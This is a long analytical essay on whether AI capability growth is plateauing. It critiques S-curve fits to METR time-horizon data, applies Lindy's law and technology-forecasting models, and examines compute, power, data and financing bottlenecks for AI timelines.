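The S-curve bent so early partly because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 one minute instead of four, and GPT-5 130 minutes instead of 137. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about five times as much as the GPT-4 error (49 against 9). METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon instead, which makes the fourfold error for GPT-4 count about 700 times as much as the 5% error for GPT-5. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose time horizons had risen in a nearly straight line, and makes little use of the earlier years, which hold most of the evidence that growth was exponential. S-curve fits also tend to place the inflection point near the end of the data, and this one fell less than six months before the last data point.

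### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues offered a second model to explain why growth could have looked exponential until then. It splits a language model's time horizon into a base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and a reasoning ability, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training:

time horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Here c and g are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time. Because the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the time horizon growing at about the same pace while base ability levels off. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

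They also proved a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies any number of S-curves with equally spaced inflection points. With three curves, the product at first grows exponentially, at three times the rate of a single curve. The growth rate drops by about a third of its original value each time a curve levels off. After the last inflection point, the product can at most quadruple.

The theorem assumes that every component levels off and that no new ones arrive, which guarantees a plateau. It gives no dates, so the June 2026 date comes entirely from fitting the model to data. The simplified model only allows growth to slow, but AI time horizons have grown faster since about 2024. The full model can reproduce this speedup because it introduces reasoning suddenly, when the first reasoning models appear.

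The evidence for S-curves over exponentials in this model is weaker than it looks. The typical error was about 14 minutes with two S-curves and about 54 with two exponentials. But METR's single exponential had a typical error of only 18 minutes, and it is a special case of the version with two exponentials, with g set to zero. The two-exponential version could therefore have done equally well, so its much larger error must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They chose the constants that best explained success and failure on individual tasks, then measured the error in minutes.

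Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their second model has more adjustable constants than METR's. They did not verify that abilities multiply, and they think continued exponential growth is plausible. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, nevertheless has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

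### What the miss refutes

The 2026 results refute the single S-curve and the limit it predicted. They are a weaker test of the second model, whose forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Measurements from the first half of the year could not have favoured either the second model or METR's trend over the other.

Both projections were too low. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 5.4 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12, and about 11 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The second model gives about nine hours in July, with reasoning near its inflection point, so it could roughly double once more, to 18 hours. Astra's time horizon of a work week is about twice that. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then, but Astra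 has probably passed the plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted.

The new data don't rule out the idea behind the model, because anyone can refit it with a later inflection point for reasoning, or add a third component, to match them. This flexibility makes the model a reasonable description of how AI has progressed but a poor guide to when progress will stop. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this when they reduce the question to whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which they leave to people who know the field.

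They were also right that the exponential forecast was fragile, although it failed in the opposite direction from the one they expected. People close to the measurements also underestimated progress. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reviews a METR employee's own forecasts for 2026, made on 14 January. A month later, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### What METR's tasks can register

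To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to set an upper bound on its ability, so its interval extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

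Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR runs out of sufficiently hard tasks only because it measures at 50% success. He is right that even Mythos Preview has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%, and that many jobs need more than 50% reliability. But METR can't simply switch to a stricter standard. METR explains that it fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to each model's results, so the 50% and 80% time horizons are not independent measurements. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's estimated 80% time horizon, because they make the fitted curve less steep. A time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

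If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the lengths of its longest tasks, the measured growth rate will be wrong for the models that matter most to forecasters.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the time a person needs doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that METR's assumption was close over most of the range, but that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 5. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising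 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The corrected estimates predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data better than the older method did on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the 2026 figures.

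How difficulty rises with task length matters more for future measurements. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly on tasks longer than those METR has used, which took up to 30 hours. Suppose each doubling of task length makes tasks one unit harder for AI up to 16 hours, and three units harder beyond that. If models improved by three units a year, their time horizon would grow eightfold each year until it reached 16 hours, then only double each year. The chart would show a sharp slowdown although the models were improving as fast as before. If difficulty instead barely rose over some range of longer tasks, progress would appear to speed up for a time.

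### A straight line or an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models, while time horizons have risen exponentially. These trends are broadly consistent under a rule of thumb cited by Naam, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every 4.3 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a similar doubling time of four months for METR's original chart.

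Neither scale is the true one. METR's estimate doubled from about six hours for GPT-5.2 to twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. Measured in hours, that is as much progress as in the whole earlier history of AI, but few people would describe the two models that way. The ECI avoids this oddity, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an abstract ability score for each model, much like the ECI's. After rescaling, these scores followed METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did.

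Whether progress counts as slowing down depends on the scale. If the ECI's growth halved to seven points a year, time horizons would still multiply by about 2.6 every year, and a chart in hours would keep getting steeper. If time horizons instead grew by a steady 16 hours a year, from 16 to 32 to 48 to 64, a chart in hours would show a straight line, but the ECI's yearly gains would shrink from 5 points to about 2.9 and then 2.1. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown therefore has to name the scale, but one who predicts a complete stop does not, because a stop looks the same on every scale.

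### Has progress sped up?

Several groups have studied whether AI progress is accelerating, and their results also help show whether it is levelling off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight types of curve predicted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this.

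On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't trained their models for, or because Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data for it.

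This partly supports Ge and colleagues' proposal, since they and Epoch AI both attribute the progress since 2024 to reasoning. They differ on whether that progress has started to level off, which Epoch AI's test was not designed to detect. Of the curves it tested, only those with separate or broken lines could represent a slowdown, because the other six types were straight or bent upwards. A steeper line since 2024 also doesn't mean that progress is still accelerating.

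METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covers a later period, estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

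It is also unclear how much the faster progress cost. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. Naam reads their work as showing that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If so, progress could have sped up even while returns were falling, as happened in the chip industry, and the speed-up might last only as long as the funding does. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling this.

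### Flat results outside the benchmarks

The best evidence for a slowdown comes from ordinary work inside OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart showing how often its models completed real research tasks from January to July. The models finished 86% of the shortest tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes, without human help. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used the chart to estimate the models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. He estimated it at roughly 15 minutes for the whole period, and July's results were about the same as the average.

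If these tasks had followed METR's trend of doubling every four months, results in July would have been about 1.7 times those in April, the middle of the period, and the time horizon would have been around 25 minutes instead of 15. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but it could be due to chance because it comes from one month's results from one company. The slow growth that Naam found from June to October also suggests that progress was slower than METR's trend.

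The flat line might also reflect what researchers ask the models to do. Suppose half of their ten-minute tasks are easy and half hard, and a model completes 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or about 78% overall. A better model completes 99% and 70%. If researchers trust it more and make three quarters of its tasks hard ones, its overall rate is 77%, so the chart shows no progress even though the model has improved on both kinds of task. Naam's figures allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, but a gradual shift towards harder work would be difficult to correct for. OpenAI could rule it out by giving every new model the same sample of past tasks.

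Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may carry over only partly to other tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on the first kind, which includes mathematics and coding. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America summarizes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that AI is weak at such work, but METR has no earlier results to compare them with, so they don't show whether it has stopped improving.

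### How soon a plateau would show

The latest public figures are close to the recent trend. GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points over GPT-5 on the ECI in 13 months, a rate of about 15 points a year. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to about 40 hours for Astra in seven months. That is a doubling every four months, although the two estimates used different tasks.

The next table shows how far new models would fall behind these trends if progress stopped or continued at half speed. The assumed trends are a gain of 14 ECI points a year and a doubling of the time horizon every four months.

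| Months after the change | ECI, full stop | ECI, half speed | Time horizon, full stop | Time horizon, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 points too low | 2 points | 2 times too short | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 9 points | 5 points | 4 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 14 points | 7 points | 8 times | 2.8 times |

METR's error margins have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate. If progress stopped completely, the gap between METR's results and the earlier trend would take about eight months to exceed twice the usual margin, and about ten to exceed the wider one. The ECI might reveal the stop somewhat sooner. If record-setting models normally land within three points of the ECI trend, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a nine-point shortfall after eight months. If progress slowed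 to half speed instead of stopping, each of these delays would double.

Outsiders would also see a change in pace late, because companies finish models months before they release them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from a jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. The same delay would hide a slowdown, since developers who stopped making progress at the end of November 2026 could keep setting public records for perhaps four more months with models they already had.

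Given these delays, a complete stop in progress would probably become visible to the public after about a year, near the end of 2027, and a halving of the pace after about two years. Staff with access to unreleased models could notice a few months earlier. Withholding models, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, could make public results level off sooner. The wait may be longer for tasks that need judgement, because METR must first repeat its new tests on several generations of models.

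## How long should a trend be expected to last when its limit is unknown?

AI measurements do not yet show a limit, and a plateau would probably take about a year to become visible. Some forecasters have to make a forecast before then, without a model of AI progress that they trust. They can still base it on the trend's age, or on how wrong simple extrapolations have been for other technologies.

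### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers set in Lindy's, a delicatessen.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott thought of a simple argument for such a rule while visiting Berlin as a tourist in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott saw nothing special about the date of his visit, so he treated it as a random moment in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. The Wall would then last between a third of its age and three times its age, or between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

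Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, made this a general rule. Suppose a trend is a years old and will last T years in total. It will continue for at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that the fraction of its life already over, a/T, is at most a/(a + t). If now is a random moment, that fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so:

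chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t)

Scott Alexander applies this rule to AI in his essay on Astral Codex Ten. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Under the rule, it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. Alexander would rather forecast from an understanding of AI progress, but he offers the rule as a default for people who think nobody understands it. He thinks anyone who treats AI as a mystery but expects the trend to end soon should explain why they reject this default.

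Under this rule, the median remaining lifetime of a seven-year-old trend is another seven years. Alexander writes that the trend should last that long "on average", but the mean is infinite because very long lifetimes are not rare enough. The trend has a 10% chance of lasting 63 more years and a 1% chance of lasting 693. If a forecaster sets a maximum, the mean they calculate depends mostly on that choice. It is 19 years if they count at most 100 future years, and 35 if they count at most 1,000.

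*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes another version of the law, in which the mean remaining life equals the trend's age. The chance of lasting t more years is then (a/(a + t))². For a seven-year-old trend, the median remaining life falls to 2.9 years and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%. The phrase "about as long again" could describe either version, but they cannot both be right.

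### When did the trend begin?

The starting date matters even more than the choice of version. The table uses Gott's formula with three dates that a forecaster could defend.

| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% | 42% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

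The improvement of neural networks since 2012 and the pace of that improvement since 2024 are different trends. Someone who needs to know only whether neural networks will keep improving can measure the trend from 2012. But a forecast that relies on the pace since 2024 should measure from 2024, because the earlier years tell us little about how long that pace can last.

Alexander's own wording favours the later date, because he says the median time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since it last did. Epoch AI found that progress on most of its measures sped up with the first reasoning models, so that time would be counted from 2024. A change of shape can also be an acceleration, so the 50% chance of a change within that time is not the chance of a plateau, and the rule gives no way to divide it between speeding up and slowing down.

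Ord points out that similar reasoning can apply to anything that accumulates, such as an album's sales. If researchers use up a technique's possibilities by working on it, total effort may be a better measure of its age than time. If effort triples every year, the total doubles in about eight months. The median remaining life is then eight months instead of seven years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 89%. By the same reasoning, the trend had only a one-in-three chance of surviving each earlier year. It has survived several in a row, which is evidence against measuring the age of an AI trend by effort.

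*Against the Copernicans* (Crooked Timber, 2007) shows that applying the rule to several things at once can produce contradictions. Take a 14-year-old trend and an unrelated play that opened two years ago. The rule gives the trend an 88% chance of lasting two more years and the play a 50% chance. But the trend and the play have also been running together for two years, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will continue. That is possible only if the trend is certain to continue whenever the play does, which is absurd. Multiplying their separate chances gives a more sensible 44%.

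One reader replied that Gott's rule applies only if the present moment isn't special, and that in such cases it is special. This keeps the rule valid but makes it less useful, because a forecaster has to decide which description of a trend to apply it to, and the rule provides no way to choose.

### Is now a random moment?

Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the couple invited the guests specifically to see its beginning (*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott, 2007).

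People may tend to ask how long a trend will last when it starts to look strained. If they asked only in the last quarter of a trend's life, a seven-year-old trend would have at most two years and four months left. But interest can also peak early, when a new technique first impresses people. If they asked only in the first quarter, the same trend would have at least 21 years left.

People have asked the question about AI at many different times, so either bias is less likely to be extreme. In January 2018, when deep learning was about five years old, Marcus suggested that it might be approaching a wall. Gott's rule would then have given it a little over a one-in-three chance of lasting until now.

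Lindy's law can also hold when the forecaster isn't observing the trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, called its hazard rate, but the forecaster doesn't know the rate. A trend with a hazard rate of 50% has less than a 1% chance of surviving seven years, while one with a rate of 5% has a 70% chance. A trend that has lasted seven years therefore probably had a low rate all along, and surviving did not make it more robust. Ord shows that if every rate from zero up to some maximum seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that a trend of age a lasts t more years approaches a/(a + t) as the trend gets older.

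This argument makes assumptions about the hazard rate instead of assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment. There must be some chance that the rate is very close to zero, or the formula will eventually overestimate how long trends last. The rate may also rise as a technique gets older and easy improvements run out. If it rises in proportion to the trend's age, Ord's mathematics gives the squared formula and therefore the 40% chance of ending within two years. If it rises exponentially, as the death rate does for people in later life, Lindy's law fails altogether. A trend that depends on exponentially growing budgets might be closer to the exponential case.

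### When we know more than the age

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument fails once the forecaster knows how old the thing is. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes how he tested Gott's confidence in the rule. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

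Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special because they were picked for their age. Caves agrees that about half the dogs in a large random group will be in the first half of their lives, but he objects that this doesn't give a ten-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 20. Once we know a dog's age, its prospects depend on how long dogs live. Caves would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

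Both are right about different properties of a forecast. Ord shows that if we estimate each person's remaining life as equal to their age, and do this in every year of their life, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But many estimates will be far off, including nearly all of those for babies and very old people. A forecaster who cares about one trend, such as AI progress, gains little from knowing that the errors balance out over many others.

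Gott's successful tests don't settle this either. He recorded how long 313 world leaders had been in power when his 1993 article appeared. His 95% range for how much longer each would stay ran from 1/39 of that time to 39 times it, and it was correct for 295 of the 312 leaders whose cases he could decide. But for a seven-year-old trend, the same range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, so a rule can pass such a test and still be a poor guide to the next two years.

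Gott accepts that better information can narrow the range. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the article appeared, and the table shows three ranges for how much longer he would stay in office.

| Information used | 95% range, in further days |
|---|---|
| Time in office alone | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 |

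Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days, so all three ranges were correct, the last by a single day. Gott considers the widest range useful where no comparable cases exist. AI forecasters have partial knowledge, since they know roughly how long data centres take to build and what they cost, but not how far a training method will go. Even this partial knowledge should change the 22%. Caves adds that watching how something develops usually helps more than refining the assumptions made at the start.

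### What other technologies' trends suggest

A forecaster can also measure how wrong extrapolations have been for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. After a bad year, the technology resumes improving at its old rate but remains permanently behind where it would have been.

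To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the recent past and extended it from the latest cost. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used, the simplest version of their model gives:

typical error = K × √(h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The second, h²/m, comes from estimating the drift from a short record, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the record. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error is 1.1 times K one year ahead, 5.5 times K after ten years and 10 times K after 20.

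Farmer and Lafond tested this on historical data for 53 technologies, including memory chips, solar panels and milk production. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every forecast length. They found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

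The model includes no limit or end to the trend. Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, and the hindcast errors include the effect of those breaks. A new forecast made this way therefore allows for breaks only to the extent that they affected the technologies in the sample. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

That sample probably makes breaks look less serious than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their records showed no statistically significant improvement. They made this choice using the complete records, which a forecaster would not have had partway through. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse might have been dropped. They report that the results were not sensitive to which data they included, but the check they describe in detail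 removed technologies at random.

About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, most of which became cheaper by less than 10% a year. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so forecast errors for AI would probably be larger too. Costs may also be easier to extrapolate than performance. In Sood and colleagues' hindcasts of performance, assuming no change for five years was more accurate than extending an exponential.

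### The two rules side by side

Farmer and Lafond's own example is the price of solar panels, which fell by an average of about 10% a year over the 33 years to 2013. The table compares the results of their full formula, which includes the tendency of good years to follow good years, with those of Gott's rule for a 33-year-old trend.

| Years ahead | Gott's rule: trend has ended | Random walk: median price, relative to 2013 | Random walk: 95% range | Random walk: price no lower than in 2013 |
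|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 82% | 49–137% | 22% |
| 5 | 13% | 61% | 24–153% | 14% |
| 10 | 23% | 37% | 9–153% | 8% |

The two rules measure different risks. Gott's rule gives the chance that the trend has ended, which grows every year. The random walk gives the chance of having made no progress, which shrinks over time because steady improvement eventually outweighs bad luck. Farmer and Lafond put this chance at about 5% by 2030.

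A disappointing result over two years is therefore more likely to be noise than the end of the trend. The possibility of an end matters more over ten years, but the random walk accounts for it only through the breaks in its sample. Farmer and Lafond found slower progress beyond 11 years, which is weak evidence that some trends end for good.

The random walk is less sensitive to the starting date than Gott's rule. For a ten-year forecast, using seven years of data instead of 14 raises the random walk's typical error by less than a fifth if the shocks are the same size. Under Gott's rule, using the shorter period raises the chance that the trend will have ended from 42% to 59%. But the starting date still affects the random walk's estimated drift, and AI has improved considerably faster since 2024 than before. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error also works only with more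 than three yearly changes, so a forecaster with yearly data cannot yet apply it to the trend since the first reasoning models.

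## How should an AI timeline forecast allow for an unseen limit?

A forecaster can give a probability to a limit they cannot see. One way is to estimate when AI would reach some milestone if the present trend continued, and then how likely the trend is to last that long. The forecaster can then adjust the result for known shortages, a possible speed-up and whatever might follow a stall.

### Adding a hazard rate

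Suppose a milestone needs four more years of the current trend, and the trend has the same chance of ending each year (its hazard rate). At a hazard rate of 5%, the probability that the trend lasts all four years is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. At 15%, it is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. If the milestone needs eight years, the probabilities fall to about 66% and 27%.

Lindy's law provides a rough check on these rates. It implies that over the next four years, a trend that began in 2012 has an average chance of ending of about 6% a year, compared with 11% for one that began in 2019 and 24% for one that began in 2024.

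To turn a survival probability into a date, the forecaster must also assume what happens after a stall. In the next table, the assumption is that progress stops for ten years and then resumes at its old pace, with no second stall.

| Years of trend needed | Hazard rate | Chance of arriving on time | Median wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 81% | 4 years | 5.9 years |
| 4 | 15% | 52% | 4 years | 8.8 years |
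| 8 | 5% | 66% | 8 years | 11.4 years |
| 8 | 15% | 27% | 18 years | 15.3 years |

In the first row, the risk of a stall does not change the median, but it adds a nearly one-in-five chance of waiting 14 years. The median changes only once the total risk exceeds one half, and then it increases by the full length of the stall. For the four-year milestone, raising the hazard rate from 15% to 16% moves the median from 4 years to 14.

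Two forecasters who agree about almost everything could therefore publish medians ten years apart. Real forecasts change less abruptly, because forecasters are also unsure how many more years the trend must continue and how long a stall would last. Even so, a forecaster should publish the chance of arriving on time as well as the median.

A forecaster who doesn't know what will stop a trend also can't rule out something speeding it up. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance to a ten-year stall, 60% to the present pace and 20% to twice that pace. For a milestone four years away at the present pace, the median wait is still four years, but there is a 20% chance that it takes only two.

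The most discussed cause of a speed-up is AI that does AI research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers thought that substantial automation of this research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, a level they have since reached. Some people go further and expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without extra hardware. The usual objection is that new algorithms need large experiments, which need more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this objection is weaker than it looks, though the author calls it a rough research note. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* expects trends to slow by default. The evidence so far doesn't justify giving either a speed-up or a slowdown a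 probability of zero.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

A hazard rate covers causes of a stall that the forecaster can't identify. Other causes are already visible, and some have approximate dates, so the forecaster can build them into the main forecast.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that computing power, investment, data, chips and electricity could all keep growing at recent rates until 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. According to the same report, the world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, at about 2.3 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while because the largest use only about 2.5% of it, but at those rates a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years.

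A company's total computing power faces a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply. That supply may already be growing more slowly than this example assumes, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from six times in 2023.

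Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates for the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it:

| Investment in computing power | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About half a year |
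| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion therefore have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, a company would first have a trillion-dollar stock of chips around 2035 instead of 2030.

The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared in spending. The 2025 lead-time estimate assumed that OpenAI's computing power would grow by a factor of 2.2 each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, by November 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing power was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. But lead times would affect new projects first, and the companies are still receiving chips from earlier projects.

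Training time may reach its limit sooner. Training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029, and thinks longer runs would not be worthwhile. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

Electricity is harder to add quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Developers can avoid part of this problem by spreading a training run over several sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site in January 2028 would have the capacity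 of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, but the largest one planned for that date would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. This is only a weak sign of slowing, because companies may still announce new sites or enlarge other ones.

Text written by people may run short before 2030, since training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and projects that it will grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the available data. Beyond that, developers depend on data generated by AI models, which works best where a computer can check the answers.

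Money is the least predictable input. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Lenders were evidently betting on future growth. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies will then depend more on lenders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a power plant.

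Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require AI investment to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, or almost 1% of world output, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Growth in computing power will therefore probably slow between 2027 and the early 2030s. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues for a similar date. Nearly all the other estimates come from Epoch AI, so they could share mistakes. Their ranges are also wide. Epoch projects that between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents will be available for training in 2030, a gap equal to more than two years of growth in the largest training runs at recent rates.

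None of these shortages implies a sudden stop. Even if investment stayed flat, companies would add better chips to their stock every year and could keep training models on them.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned such a slowdown into dates. In their model, AI improves because developers use more computing power for training and because better algorithms get more out of it. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, for experiments. After a short adjustment, this gives:

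growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

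Whitfill and colleagues argue that e must have been constant from 2019 to 2025, because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates. They checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in training method. A single value of e, about 0.45, fitted both families well, so ten times the training compute nearly triples the time horizon.

They then took OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower pace would continue. This moved the projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone that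 needs two more doublings after 2028 then arrives 14 months late, and a milestone that needs ten more arrives almost six years late.

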